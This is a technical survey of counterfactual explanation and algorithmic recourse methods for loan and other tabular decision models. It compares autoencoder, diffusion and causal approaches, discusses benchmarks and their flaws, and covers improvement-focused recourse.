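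On credit card data, REVISE changed a median of nine features, compared with two for Ustun and colleagues' method. For one customer, Ustun and colleagues' method mainly suggested raising the latest payment from $80 to $6,010. REVISE made seven changes, including cutting the months overdue from 12 to about 1 and, oddly, lowering the latest payment to $28. Some of these changes may be reconstruction errors, since REVISE compares the original row with the decoder's output and counts every difference. When the model was a neural network, REVISE gave the same customer a latest bill of $2,060 but a highest bill in the past six months of only $1,549, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues point out. The decoder had learned roughly how the two columns vary together, but not that the highest bill must be at least as large as the latest one.

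C-CHVAE, Pawelczyk and colleagues' 2019 method, needs no gradients from the lender's model. Like growing spheres, it searches outwards, but it starts from the person's code and decodes each candidate to check the prediction. The autoencoder also takes the unchangeable features as given, so suggestions for a 22-year-old should suit someone of that age. On two credit datasets, C-CHVAE's suggestions were outliers less often than those of three older methods, by up to 20 percentage points on Give Me Some Credit, but they required larger percentile shifts.

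If the search goes beyond the range of codes in the training data, C-CHVAE stops and reports that no counterfactual is consistent with the data. REVISE has no such rule, so it tries to produce a row for anyone, even if the autoencoder was trained on too few similar people to rebuild the original row accurately.

### Turning noise into rows

A diffusion model trains a network to remove random noise added to real data over many steps. It can then turn noise into a new row. To get a counterfactual, one starts from a noisy copy of the person's row and guides each noise-removal step towards approval and the original values.

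Nudging works for income, which can rise by a dollar, but not for categories, because there is nothing between a 36-month loan and a 60-month one. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible, since ten columns with five options each have almost 10 million. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2026), in *Tabular diffusion counterfactual explanations*, get around this with the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces a hard choice with shares that add up to 1:

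shareᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

πᵢ is the model's current probability for option i, gᵢ is random noise, and τ is a setting called the temperature. If the probabilities of the two loan terms are 0.7 and 0.3, and the noise happens to be zero, the shares are also 0.7 and 0.3 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.3 they are about 0.94 and 0.06. Shares can change gradually, so the lender's model can push them in one direction, and at the end the largest share becomes the answer. A very low temperature makes the shares almost all-or-nothing and the push disappears, while a high one makes the approximation poor.

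The table gives results for data from Lending Club, an American loan company. Distance covers only the numerical features, and the last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the loan term.

| Method | Distance | Validity | IM1 | Mismatch in loan term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 0.34 | 60% | 1.33 | 0.12 |
| FACE | 0.69 | 85% | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| REVISE | 0.59 | 99% | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C-CHVAE | 0.56 | 99% | 0.57 | 0.09 |
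| Diffusion | 0.59 | 99% | 0.63 | 0.01 |

C-CHVAE does slightly better than diffusion on distance and IM1, so diffusion's clear advantage here is on the loan term. But the loan term is the dataset's only categorical column and has two values, so one could run a search once for each value, as Wachter and colleagues did with race. Give Me Some Credit, the other lending dataset, also has only one categorical column. These tests therefore provide little evidence about tables with many categories, where diffusion would be most useful.

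Matching the loan term may not help applicants either. Zhang and colleagues found that the credit score dominated the model's decisions and that the term mattered much less. The other methods mostly left the term unchanged, while diffusion adjusted it to match the approved group. This adjustment improves the plausibility score but may give an applicant one more thing to change for little benefit. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many features their method changes.

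They do show how plausibility trades off against distance. Without the pull towards the original row, the average distance on Lending Club rose from 0.59 to 0.88 and IM1 improved from 0.63 to 0.54. The most typical approved customers are far from the threshold, so looking more like them means changing more. These averages over 1,000 test cases could hide poor results for unusual people. Like REVISE, the method has no built-in way to withhold a suggestion.

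When the data include few people like the applicant, giving no suggestion is probably better than giving one based on an invented data point, as long as nobody takes this to mean that the prediction can't be changed. For example, if a lender has few customers under 25, a plausibility check may reject every change that would get a 22-year-old approved, just because the lender has seen nobody make it. Only a search of the reachable set, which contains every combination of feature values the applicant could attain, can show that no such change exists.

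### Which states exist, and which moves people make

All these methods learn from snapshots, usually one row per person. They show which states exist, but not whether this applicant can move from one to another. The customers along a FACE path at 90%, 70% and 50% utilisation may be three people who have each stayed at the same level for years. Density, like distance, doesn't depend on direction, so unless someone adds a condition, a path from no degree to a doctorate works equally well in reverse. Poyiadzi and colleagues left it to future work to check whether FACE's suggestions match the changes people really make.

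Madaan and Bedathur (2026), in *Follow the Herd*, try to learn this from records that follow the same people over time. They define the cost of a move as

cost(x′ | x) = −log p(x′ | x)

where p(x′ | x) is the probability that someone in state x is in state x′ at the next time step. If 20% of people in the applicant's position make a certain change within a year, it costs 1.6, and if 1% do, it costs 4.6. Nobody has to write a cost function or list the unchangeable features, because people in the records almost never change race or get younger. A diffusion model learns the probabilities, and the lender's model steers it towards approval. Repeating the process gives a plan over several years.

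In one example, a lender refuses a 29-year-old woman who works as a software developer and has $83,000 in the bank. The method, DDAR, suggests that she stay in the same job for another year and raise her balance to $127,000. DiCE suggests that she become a scientist with a higher level of education while remaining the same age. FACE suggests that she match the record of a 42-year-old man of another race with $602,000.

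DDAR's advice looks much more sensible, but the comparison is lopsided because Madaan and Bedathur did not tell DiCE and FACE to hold race and sex fixed, which both methods can do. On the loan data, DDAR averaged 1.25 and every other method averaged at least 68 on a hand-written score, where lower is better. The score adds 100 points for certain impossible changes, such as getting younger, and penalties of this kind must account for most of the gap. DDAR's suggestion also gets the developer's balance wrong. In these data, each year's balance is the previous balance plus the year's cash flow. DDAR puts that cash flow at about $22,000, so the developer should end up with $105,000.

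A more serious problem is that the experiments used no real person's history. Madaan and Bedathur generated the loan and graduate admissions histories from rules they wrote, and extended real census records with invented later years. The experiments show that DDAR can learn such rules from many examples. But a real lender may have only one application from many of the people it refused, and would have the least data on people in rare circumstances.

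Even with complete histories, a common change is not always an easy one. Many people in the applicant's position might take a second job because they have no choice, while few might think to ask for a higher credit limit. If women in the records seldom got promoted, the method would treat promotion as hard for women and steer them away from it. Some changes also happen without people doing anything, as in the developer's plan, which is mostly to wait a year. Telling these changes apart from the effects of an action requires a causal model.

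## How the methods compare on standard datasets

The inventors of these methods mostly tested them on data, models and measures they chose themselves, so results from different papers are hard to compare. For example, Dong and colleagues ran DiCE on a different model from the one they used for their own method, and Madaan and Bedathur let DiCE and FACE change race and sex. A benchmark avoids such problems by running many methods on the same people and models and scoring them the same way. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 methods, the largest collection so far.

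### Five measures

Here xᵢ is person i's row, x′ᵢ is the counterfactual that a method returns, y* is the desired prediction and N is the number of people.

| Measure | Formula | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = y*] | higher |
| Proximity (L2) | (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖₂ | lower |
| Sparsity (L0) | (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖₀ | lower |
| Plausibility (yNN) | (1/N) Σᵢ (1/5) Σⱼ ‖x′ᵢ − zᵢⱼ‖₂ | lower |
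| Runtime | Σ tᵢ | lower |

1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. L2 is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and L0 is the number of columns that change. The rows zᵢ₁ to zᵢ₅ are the five training rows nearest to the counterfactual, and tᵢ is the time taken for person i.

Ahmed and colleagues first rescale each numerical column to run from 0 to 1. Suppose incomes in the loan example run from 0 to $10,000 a month and open loans from 0 to 10. A raise of $1,600 then has an L2 of 0.16, and cutting utilisation by 40 points has an L2 of 0.40. Closing both loans and cutting utilisation by 15 points has an L2 of √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25, which is smaller than that of the 40-point cut, although it was larger by the MAD distance. If one customer in the data earned $100,000 a month, the L2 of the raise would fall to 0.016. Switching between one-hot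 categories changes two columns by 1 each, for an L2 of 1.41, which is more than going from the lowest income in the data to the highest.

The same name can also stand for different measures. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), an earlier benchmark of 11 methods, defines yNN as the share of a counterfactual's five nearest neighbours that get the same prediction as the counterfactual, so higher is better. The newer version does not use the neighbours' predictions, so a refused applicant's own unchanged row could score very well if many other refused people resemble her.

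### The main comparison

Ahmed and colleagues used four main datasets: Adult (census records), COMPAS (criminal records), Boston Housing and Credit. They trained four types of model on each: a linear model, a neural network, a random forest and a Bayesian neural network, which averages predictions over many sets of weights. For each combination they tested up to 50 cases with an unfavourable prediction. Not every method works with every model, which left about 200 combinations. They mostly kept the settings each method's inventors used, so some methods might do better with tuning.

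The table shows six of the methods, including two not yet described. CFVAE uses an autoencoder trained to respect rules about feasible changes, and ROAR looks for changes that would still work if the model shifted somewhat. The columns after the first validity column are all for the neural network. After encoding, the COMPAS dataset has 7 columns and the Credit dataset has 20.

| Data and method | Validity, linear model | Validity, neural network | Columns changed | L2 | yNN | Seconds |
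|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Wachter | 100% | 74% | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 40 |
| COMPAS, DiCE | 100% | 100% | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 255 |
| COMPAS, FACE | 96% | 84% | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS, C-CHVAE | 100% | 100% | 1.2 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| COMPAS, CFVAE | 100% | 38% | 3.5 | 1.53 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| COMPAS, ROAR | 100% | 88% | 7.0 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 28 |
| Credit, Wachter | 100% | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 38 |
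| Credit, DiCE | 100% | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 349 |
| Credit, FACE | 86% | 90% | 6.4 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Credit, C-CHVAE | 100% | 100% | 11.9 | 2.11 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Credit, CFVAE | 100% | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| Credit, ROAR | 100% | 100% | 20.0 | 1.58 | 1.24 | 61 |

No method is best on every measure. On Credit, Wachter's method makes the smallest changes but fails for 30% of people with the neural network. CFVAE's suggestions are closest to real data but far from the person's original values. Of the other 21 methods, CoGS (2023) comes closest to doing well on all measures. With linear models and neural networks, it had a validity of at least 98% on all four datasets, changed fewer than two columns on average and took under two seconds per test. Its plausibility is unremarkable, though, with a yNN of 0.39 on Credit with the neural network. Pawelczyk and colleagues also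 found no method that was best overall.

Although the formulas for average distance divide by N, the published averages leave out the people for whom a method failed. On COMPAS, CFVAE succeeded for 19 of 50 people (38%), and its average of 3.474 changed columns is 66 changes divided by those 19 successes. If the people left out tend to need bigger changes, the averages make the advice of methods that fail often look easier to follow than it is. This may be partly why Wachter's L2 on COMPAS drops from 0.16 with the linear model to 0.07 with the neural network, while its validity drops from 100% to 74%.

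On COMPAS, ROAR changes all seven columns, including age group, race and sex, although Ahmed and colleagues say that these three can't change. Their discussion nevertheless treats all seven as things a person could alter. ROAR's average L2 is 0.37, but flipping just one yes-or-no column would give at least 1, so ROAR must usually be moving people a fraction of the way to another race or sex, as Wachter's original search did before the repair.

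Unlike the main comparison, *CARLA* measures how often each method breaks rules about which features may change. On the Adult dataset, where age, race and sex were meant to stay fixed, Wachter's method changed an average of 0.8 to 0.9 of these features per person, FACE about 1.4, and DiCE about 0.2. *CARLA* also counts redundant changes, any one of which a person could undo without losing the desired prediction.

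Ahmed and colleagues ran a separate test on the German credit data in which methods returned up to five counterfactuals per person. With a neural network, DiCE's counterfactuals were on average 1.07 from each other and 1.10 from the person. Those from Diverse Dist., which starts from real records, were on average 0.26 from each other and 0.23 from the person. All the counterfactuals from both methods were valid, so the choice between them depends on whether the extra variety justifies the extra distance.

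### Times and repeat runs

The times in the table are totals, so DiCE's 255 seconds on COMPAS is about five seconds per person. Ahmed and colleagues write that Wachter's method consistently runs in under a second. In their results, this holds for linear models, but with neural networks the method took about 40 seconds on COMPAS and Credit and 8 seconds on Adult.

Feature Tweak took more than 11 hours, or about 14 minutes per person, on Credit with a forest of 100 trees of unlimited depth. Karimi and colleagues had reported 10 to 13 seconds per person for their repaired version, on what seem to be the same data. Runtime evidently depends as much on the model and the implementation as on the method.

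CFVAE's validity on COMPAS fell from 100% to 38%, and Ahmed and colleagues use this result to warn against testing methods only on simple models. But when they drew four new samples of people from COMPAS, CFVAE's validity with the neural network averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of only 3 points. Wachter's validity rose from 74% to 88%, and DiCE's average distance rose from 0.44 to 1.33. Ahmed and colleagues call the variation minor, which is true among the four samples, but the averages differ greatly from the main results. Something other than the choice of people probably differed between the runs.

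The general warning is better supported than the CFVAE figure. LARR, a 2026 method, approximates the model with a flat boundary near each person. On COMPAS, it worked for everyone with the linear model and for nobody with the neural network, in the main run and all four repeats.

### Do the methods do what their inventors reported?

A good method can score poorly in a benchmark if it is implemented incorrectly. Ahmed and colleagues therefore listed the main claims in each method's original paper, set aside those based on mathematical proof, and tried to reproduce the others. When published numbers were available, they counted a result as reproduced if it was within 15% of the original.

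Pass counts are available for 15 of the 27 methods. Across those 15, 517 of 725 results (71%) passed. All 32 results passed for CFVAE, compared with 36 of 72 for ROAR and one of four for growing spheres. Only CFVAE and two methods designed to withstand changes to the model, APAS and ProPlace, had every tested claim rated as verified.

The other 12 methods, including Wachter's, DiCE, FACE and C-CHVAE, have no such count because the original code or data were unavailable, there were no exact figures to match, or the full experiment was too slow. Ahmed and colleagues checked that FACE's graph search worked on artificial data, and confirmed on COMPAS that DiCE's suggestions were more varied than those from versions without the variety term. These checks make a gross error in the code less likely, but they don't show that the methods perform as well as their inventors reported.

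The 15% rule is also stricter for some scores than others. A validity of 95% could fall to 81% and still pass, while a published score of exactly 0 fails if the new one differs at all. Passing shows only that the code can reproduce the original experiment. For example, CFVAE matched every published score on Adult but had the lowest validity of the six methods on COMPAS with a neural network.

### Odd stand-ins for recourse

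COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica made the dataset of the same name by combining the tool's scores with records from Broward County, Florida. The version that Karimi and colleagues used has five features (race, sex, age group, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge). These become seven columns after encoding, the same number as in *Recourse Bench*. With race, sex and age group fixed, the only possible advice is to have fewer prior offences or a less serious charge. A defendant can't do either, so a method can score 100% on COMPAS without giving anyone recourse.

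The outcome is also a problem. *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, points out that the data record new arrests, not new offences, and that arrests depend on which areas and people the police patrol. Judges can also ignore a risk score, so a different prediction might not change the decision. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) adds that, according to the tool's maker, the dataset lacks several factors the real tool uses. Advice based on a model of these data might therefore not change the real tool's score.

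Boston Housing is an even stranger choice, because its 506 rows describe neighbourhoods in the early 1970s rather than people. Two economists compiled it to estimate what households would pay for cleaner air. Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset* lists its columns, which include the local crime rate, the number of pupils per teacher and whether the area borders the Charles River. Ahmed and colleagues split house values into two classes and let every feature change, so a method can succeed by changing whether a neighbourhood borders the river.

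One column of the Boston housing dataset is 1000(B − 0.63)², where B is the share of Black residents in the town. The economists who created the dataset chose this formula because they assumed that segregation raises house prices at high values of B. The premise is racist, and the formula also makes counterfactual advice ambiguous, because a target value of 10 could mean a town that is 53% Black or 73% Black. In *sklearn.datasets.load boston*, the maintainers of the widely used library scikit-learn strongly discourage using the dataset except to teach about such problems, and they scheduled it for removal.

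The other two datasets are better suited to studying recourse, but neither is ideal. Counterfactuals on Adult show what would make a model predict that someone earns over $50,000 a year, which is not a decision people apply for. Credit does concern lending, but its source is unclear. Ahmed and colleagues cite Give Me Some Credit, which Cheon and colleagues describe as having 10 features before processing. However, the version Ahmed and colleagues use has 20 columns after encoding, including sex and age group, which matches the credit card data that Karimi and colleagues used.

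Researchers have also disagreed about what those credit card customers can change. Ustun and colleagues allow education to change but fix the number of overdue payments. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (2020), which uses what look like the same data, fixes education and lets overdue payments increase but not decrease. Ahmed and colleagues name only sex and age group as fixed. These choices could change a method's ranking even on the same data.

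### What a good score is worth

Nobody in these tests acts on the advice or reapplies, and the model stays the same except in one small test by Ahmed and colleagues. Low L0 and L2 count as good on the assumption that fewer and smaller changes are easier for people. Studies with human participants only partly support this assumption.

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 100 methods and found that researchers had tested only 21% of them with users. They also warn that evaluation can be circular. If a method's inventors define a plausible counterfactual as one close to the data, and then measure closeness to the data, a good score doesn't show whether people find the result plausible. They propose standard benchmarks with measures that user tests have shown to matter.

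Benchmarks are useful even with the present measures. Researchers can use them to identify, in minutes, methods that can't change the prediction and so aren't worth testing on people. Benchmarks can also reveal failures that a method's inventors had no reason to look for, such as LARR's on COMPAS. In 2020, Karimi and colleagues called for a public competition in which everyone would use the same model, test data and cost function, with separate tracks for additional constraints.

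Sharing code isn't enough to make rankings consistent, because benchmarks also differ in set-up. On Adult, FACE succeeded for 94% to 100% of people in *CARLA*, which reduced every categorical feature to two values, but *Recourse Bench* has no result for FACE on that dataset. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) argue that such differences make rankings unstable. Their benchmark standardises the set-up across 14 methods and 18 datasets, but doesn't include COMPAS or Boston Housing.

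A benchmark would be much more informative if it scored methods on broken rules, used only data on decisions people can apply for, and reported results for everyone, including people for whom a method failed. But it would still treat the changed row as the result of the person's actions. Pawelczyk and colleagues left out methods that use a causal model because these usually require knowing the true causal relationships. Ahmed and colleagues plan to add such methods.

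## When changing one feature changes others

Treating a changed row as the result of a person's actions assumes that features are independently manipulable, meaning that the person can change one without changing the others. This is rarely true of pay, spending, savings and debt.

Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give a small example. A lender grants a cash loan if income minus spending is at least 1, in whatever units it uses. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so the difference is only 0.5. If income could rise on its own, an extra 0.5 would be enough. But suppose her spending rises by α for each extra unit of income. After a raise of δ, the difference is

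(1 + δ) − (0.5 + αδ) = 0.5 + (1 − α)δ

and this reaches 1 when δ = 0.5/(1 − α). If she spends half of any extra income, she needs a raise of 1, which is double the naive advice. If she spends 80% of it, she needs 2.5. If α is 1 or more, no raise will ever get her the loan, because her spending goes up at least as fast as her income.

This calculation relies on a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable in terms of its causes and some unobserved noise. Here there are two:

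income := U₁

spending := α × income + U₂

The noise terms U₁ and U₂ stand for everything else that affects income and spending. The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, but not vice versa. A causal graph shows the same structure without the formulas, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

The do-operation represents an action. For example, do(income = 2) replaces the equation for income with the value 2 and leaves the equation for spending alone, so spending changes in response. The action do(spending = 0.2) cuts this applicant's spending without changing her income. This differs from looking up customers who already spend 0.2, who probably earn less than average if α is positive.

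### Working out what an action would do

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed searching over actions of this kind instead of over changed rows. In their example, an applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance is at least $225,000, and she is at $200,000. People in this example save 30% of their salary, so balance := 0.3 × salary + U. Three steps give the effect of a raise to $85,000:

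1. Infer the noise. 30% of $75,000 is $22,500, so her U is $2,500.
2. Apply the action, by replacing the equation for salary with salary := $85,000.
3. Recompute whatever depends on salary, keeping her noise the same. Her balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

Her total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, and the lender approves her.

The nearest counterfactual has the same salary and $5,000 more in the bank. With each change scaled by the feature's range, that is about twice as large a change as the $10,000 raise alone. The row with the higher salary is further from where she started because it also has $3,000 more in savings, but causal recourse counts only what she does herself and leaves out the savings that follow from the raise. Saving another $3,000 might still be hard for someone on a tight budget, and it takes time. *The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*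 (2023) warns that a search that ignores such delays can recommend actions that look easy but take too long to be practical.

So causal advice can take less effort than the nearest counterfactual, as it does here, or more, as it does when spending uses up part of a raise. Karimi and colleagues prove that it takes more only when the naive action would fail in the causal model, as long as both searches measure effort the same way and permit the same actions. They also prove that naive advice is sure to produce the intended row only if the features it changes don't affect any others. In their example, a farming team moves a rice paddy uphill to raise its yield, but each 100 metres of elevation also lowers the temperature by about 1°C, which could cancel the gain.

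They then compared the two kinds of advice for 50 people whom a model trained on the German credit data had classed as risky. On average, the naive actions required 39% more effort than the causal ones under logistic regression, and 65% more under a decision tree. One 32-year-old man wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The naive advice was to wait six years, while the causal advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. The researchers chose the causal graph themselves and estimated its equations by linear regression, so these differences are reliable only if the equations are accurate.

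A do-operation cuts a feature off from its causes, but many real actions don't. If the applicant borrows $5,000 from her family, she presumably goes on saving 30% of her salary. Karimi and colleagues model this as an additive intervention, which adds the $5,000 to the balance given by the equation. If she also got a $10,000 raise, her balance would be $33,000, whereas do(balance = $30,000) would hold it at $30,000 whatever she earned. Karimi and colleagues also distinguish features that cannot change from features that a person cannot change directly, such as a credit score, which changes when salary or savings do. An actionability constraint that froze the credit score would ignore some of the benefit of a raise.

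### When only the arrows are known

A lender may be able to draw a plausible causal graph, but it will seldom know the equations behind it. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that without the true equations, no amount of data is enough to guarantee recourse, unless the features a person changes have no effect on others.

Plečko and colleagues have a simple example of why. Let X be 1 if someone has taken a training course (the course is only there to give the letters a meaning) and 0 if not, and let W be a score that must be at least 1 for approval. U is normally distributed noise with a mean of 0. Consider two possible worlds:

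- In world A, W is U without the course and 1 + U with it.
- In world B, W is U without the course and 1 − U with it.

An applicant who hasn't taken the course has a W of 0.5, so her U is 0.5. Taking the course would raise her W to 1.5 in world A, which gets her approved, but leave it at 0.5 in world B. Ordinary data can't distinguish the two worlds, because U is symmetric around 0 and people who take the course therefore have the same distribution of scores in both. A randomised trial wouldn't help either, since it compares different people with and without the course and never shows both scores for the same person.

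Karimi and colleagues suggest two ways of giving advice anyway. One assumes that the noise is normally distributed and simply adds to each equation. It then uses Gaussian processes, which keep a whole family of curves that fit the data instead of a single best one. The search simulates each action under many of these curves and accepts it only if

average f(x′) ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of f(x′)

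where a larger γ makes the advice safer but more demanding. The other makes no assumption about the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who match the applicant on every feature that the action can't affect. For a raise, this would mean ignoring her current bank balance, although it shows that she saves slightly more than her salary would predict.

The table gives results for simulated loan applicants with seven features. "Works" means the advice gets the applicant approved under the true equations. The cost is a distance scaled by the features' ranges and expressed as a percentage.

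| How the advice treats the equations | Works, logistic regression | Cost | Works, random forest | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true ones | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 15.2 |
| Fits straight lines | 19% | 15.4 | 94% | 15.6 |
| Fits one flexible curve each | 41% | 15.6 | 92% | 15.1 |
| Gaussian processes | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 16.3 |
| Average over similar people | 94% | 23.7 | 100% | 17.9 |

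The 19% looks alarming given that the cost is almost the same as with the true equations. The likely reason is that the lowest-cost advice for a logistic regression model takes people exactly to the threshold, where a tiny error in the equations is enough to undo it. A forest's predictions change in jumps, so people tend to end up somewhat past the threshold. Much of the benefit of the Gaussian processes may therefore come from their safety margin, which one could also add to a simpler method.

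Both remedies still need the right causal graph and no hidden common causes. Data often can't show which of two features affects the other. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant for whom the data are equally consistent with savings reducing debt and with debt preventing saving. The action that takes the least effort under each assumption fails if the other is true. Changing both savings and debt directly works in either case, but takes slightly more effort.

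The strict method offers an action only if it works under every graph that fits the data, while a relaxed version requires it to work under a chosen share of them. In simulations with 20 variables and 20 candidate graphs, the strict method found advice for 341 of 1,000 people, and the advice worked for 251. Relaxing the requirement to 80% of the graphs raised the number of people with advice to 436, but the advice worked for only 184, so the number who got advice that failed rose from 90 to 252. Under the relaxed requirement, an action can fail under four graphs, and one of those may be the true one. Relaxing the requirement helped in a simulated loan problem where applicants couldn't add to their savings directly. Accepting actions that worked under half of eight graphs raised the number of people offered an action from 19 to 202 out of 1,000, and more people succeeded.

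### Trying again under different conditions

The three-step calculation carries a person's noise over unchanged from the first attempt to the second. Plečko and colleagues object that someone who reapplies is not quite the same case as before. They use the example of a student retaking an exam, where

score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

and the pass mark is 1. Office hours count as 1 if the student attended them and 0 if not. Ability, stress and sleep are noise, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A student who didn't attend has an ability of 1, a stress level of 1 and a sleep level of −1, and so scores 0. An adviser recommends office hours before the retake.

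If the noise stays the same, attending raises the score to exactly 1, so the student is certain to pass. But two weeks later the student's sleep and stress will be different, even if ability is the same. The adviser also knows only that the score was 0, which could come from an able student on a bad day or a weaker one on a good day. The table gives the chance of passing the retake, calculated from these equations.

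| Second attempt | Without office hours | With office hours |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability, stress and sleep | 0% | 100% |
| New stress and sleep, adviser knows ability | 76% | 92% |
| New stress and sleep, adviser knows only the score | 29% | 50% |
| As above, but retakes are more stressful and students sleep less | 5% | 14% |

The paper gives 76% instead of 92% because one line of its calculation counts ability once instead of twice. In the third row, half of the students would fail even if they attended office hours, and more than a quarter would pass without attending. In the last row, average stress rises by 1 and average sleep falls by 1, which more than outweighs the benefit of attending.

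Karimi and colleagues noted in 2020 that noise could include circumstances that change between loan applications, and thought that averages over similar people might then be the better guide. Plečko and colleagues try to use more of the information from the first attempt. They record the person's percentile among people with the same causes. The student is at the 50th percentile of those who skipped office hours. They then use a formula called Frank's copula to model how closely the percentile on the second attempt will follow the first. Its parameter τ is 1 if the percentile stays the same and 0 if the two percentiles are unrelated.

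The adviser can't determine τ from data with one row per person, so they have to try several values and see how much the answer changes. If some people have already acted and tried again, the adviser can use their paired results to estimate τ and test whether the formula fits. This assumes that changeable conditions such as sleep follow the same distribution the second time, which isn't true in the last row of the table. For such cases, a third method drops the copula and uses the pairs to learn directly how the new value depends on the old one and on its causes at both times. This method needs data from far more people who have tried twice.

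Plečko and colleagues used the HELOC home-credit data to simulate applicants who raised the share of their accounts with no late payments to 85% and cut their revolving balance to 20% of their limit. The possible predictions for each applicant spread out more as τ fell from 1 to 0.7. The first change seems hard to carry out. An applicant with late payments on three of ten accounts would need ten new, clean accounts to reach 85%, unless the old ones dropped off the record. But the causal graph in the test places the number of accounts before this share, so the simulated action doesn't change the number of accounts.

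The other tests used simulated second attempts. With 500 pairs, the check on the copula gave few false alarms when the formula was right, and usually detected that the formula was wrong when every person's percentile could only go up. In the second case, the copula predicted worse than a method that ignored the first attempt, and the method that learned from the pairs did best. Trying this with real applicants would require a lender to keep records of people who followed its advice and reapplied. Those people might differ from the ones who gave up, and the methods can correct for this only if the difference shows in the recorded features.

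Conditions can also drift in one direction. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) simulated features with a trend over time. They found that causal advice failed more often when the trend was stronger, even though the decision model never changed.

### Changing the prediction or changing the outcome

All of this advice is meant to get a person approved. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the prediction, from improvement, a change in the real outcome. It gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. Vaccination is a cause variable because it influences whether someone is infected, and a cough is an effect variable because infection influences it. The model uses both because both help it predict infection.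 Taking cough drops may therefore get a visitor admitted without making them any less infectious.

Causal recourse doesn't prevent this, because it models how changing one feature affects others but leaves out the true outcome, Y. Improvement-focused recourse adds Y to the causal model and makes it the target. In the table, x(a) is the person's feature values after action a and all its side effects, Y = 1 is the good outcome, and γ is the required probability of that outcome.

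| | Minimise | Subject to | What one has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | dist(x, x′) | f(x′) ≥ t | The model's predictions |
| Causal recourse | cost(a; x) | f(x(a)) ≥ t | Also how the features affect each other |
| Improvement-focused recourse | cost(a; x) | P(Y = 1 given x and do(a)) ≥ γ | How the features and Y affect each other |

The lender's model f doesn't appear in the last row. Since changing an effect of Y takes effort and doesn't affect Y, the search recommends changes only to causes of Y. If the full causal equations are known, the method can estimate the individual's chance of improvement. If only the causal graph is known and there are no hidden common causes, it uses the average chance for similar people.

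König and colleagues leave out acceptance deliberately. If improvement already leads to acceptance, requiring both is redundant. If it doesn't, they think it wrong to hide a route to real improvement because the model is too crude to notice it. An applicant who wants the loan might reply that improvement alone is not much use to her, so they also work out when acceptance will follow. Suppose the model's average score for people who take the action equals their true chance of a good outcome, γ. Those it accepts score at most 1 and those it refuses score at most t, so if a share η gets accepted,

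γ ≤ η × 1 + (1 − η) × t, which means η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t).

With t = 0.5, a 95% chance of improvement guarantees at least a 90% chance of acceptance, while a 75% chance guarantees at least 50%. When the advice is based on averages over similar people, the best possible predictor meets the condition if there are no hidden common causes and the new rows resemble ones in the training data. Changing a cause preserves the relationship between the features and the outcome, but taking cough drops alters that relationship by creating infected people without a cough. When the advice uses a person's full equations, the guarantee requires a predictor that also uses their earlier row and the actions they took.

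König and colleagues compared the three approaches on four simulated datasets. On the three where changing effect variables was possible and worthwhile, nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse got people accepted but improved almost nobody's outcome. In one dataset, about hiring programmers, the advice from both methods to every rejected candidate was to polish their profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for instance by making more contributions. The advice from improvement-focused recourse was to get a degree or gain experience. Its advice generally took more effort to follow, but it nearly always still got people accepted when a different, similarly accurate model made the decision, while the other advice usually didn't.

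On the fourth dataset, where every feature was a cause of the outcome, causal recourse also improved outcomes, but only for about half of the people, because it stopped as soon as the predicted chance reached 50%. A simpler compromise may therefore be to run ordinary causal recourse but allow changes only to causes and set a higher target score. König and colleagues prove that, if the model is accurate and there are no hidden common causes, a guaranteed score then implies at least that chance of improvement, averaged over similar people.

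The experiments assumed correct causal knowledge, which is a strong assumption when the outcome is as vague as being a good employee. Like other actionable advice, improvement-focused advice can hide the reason for a decision, so König and colleagues would also show other explanations to anyone who wants to contest the decision. They accept that gaming a model may be justified if its task is morally questionable.

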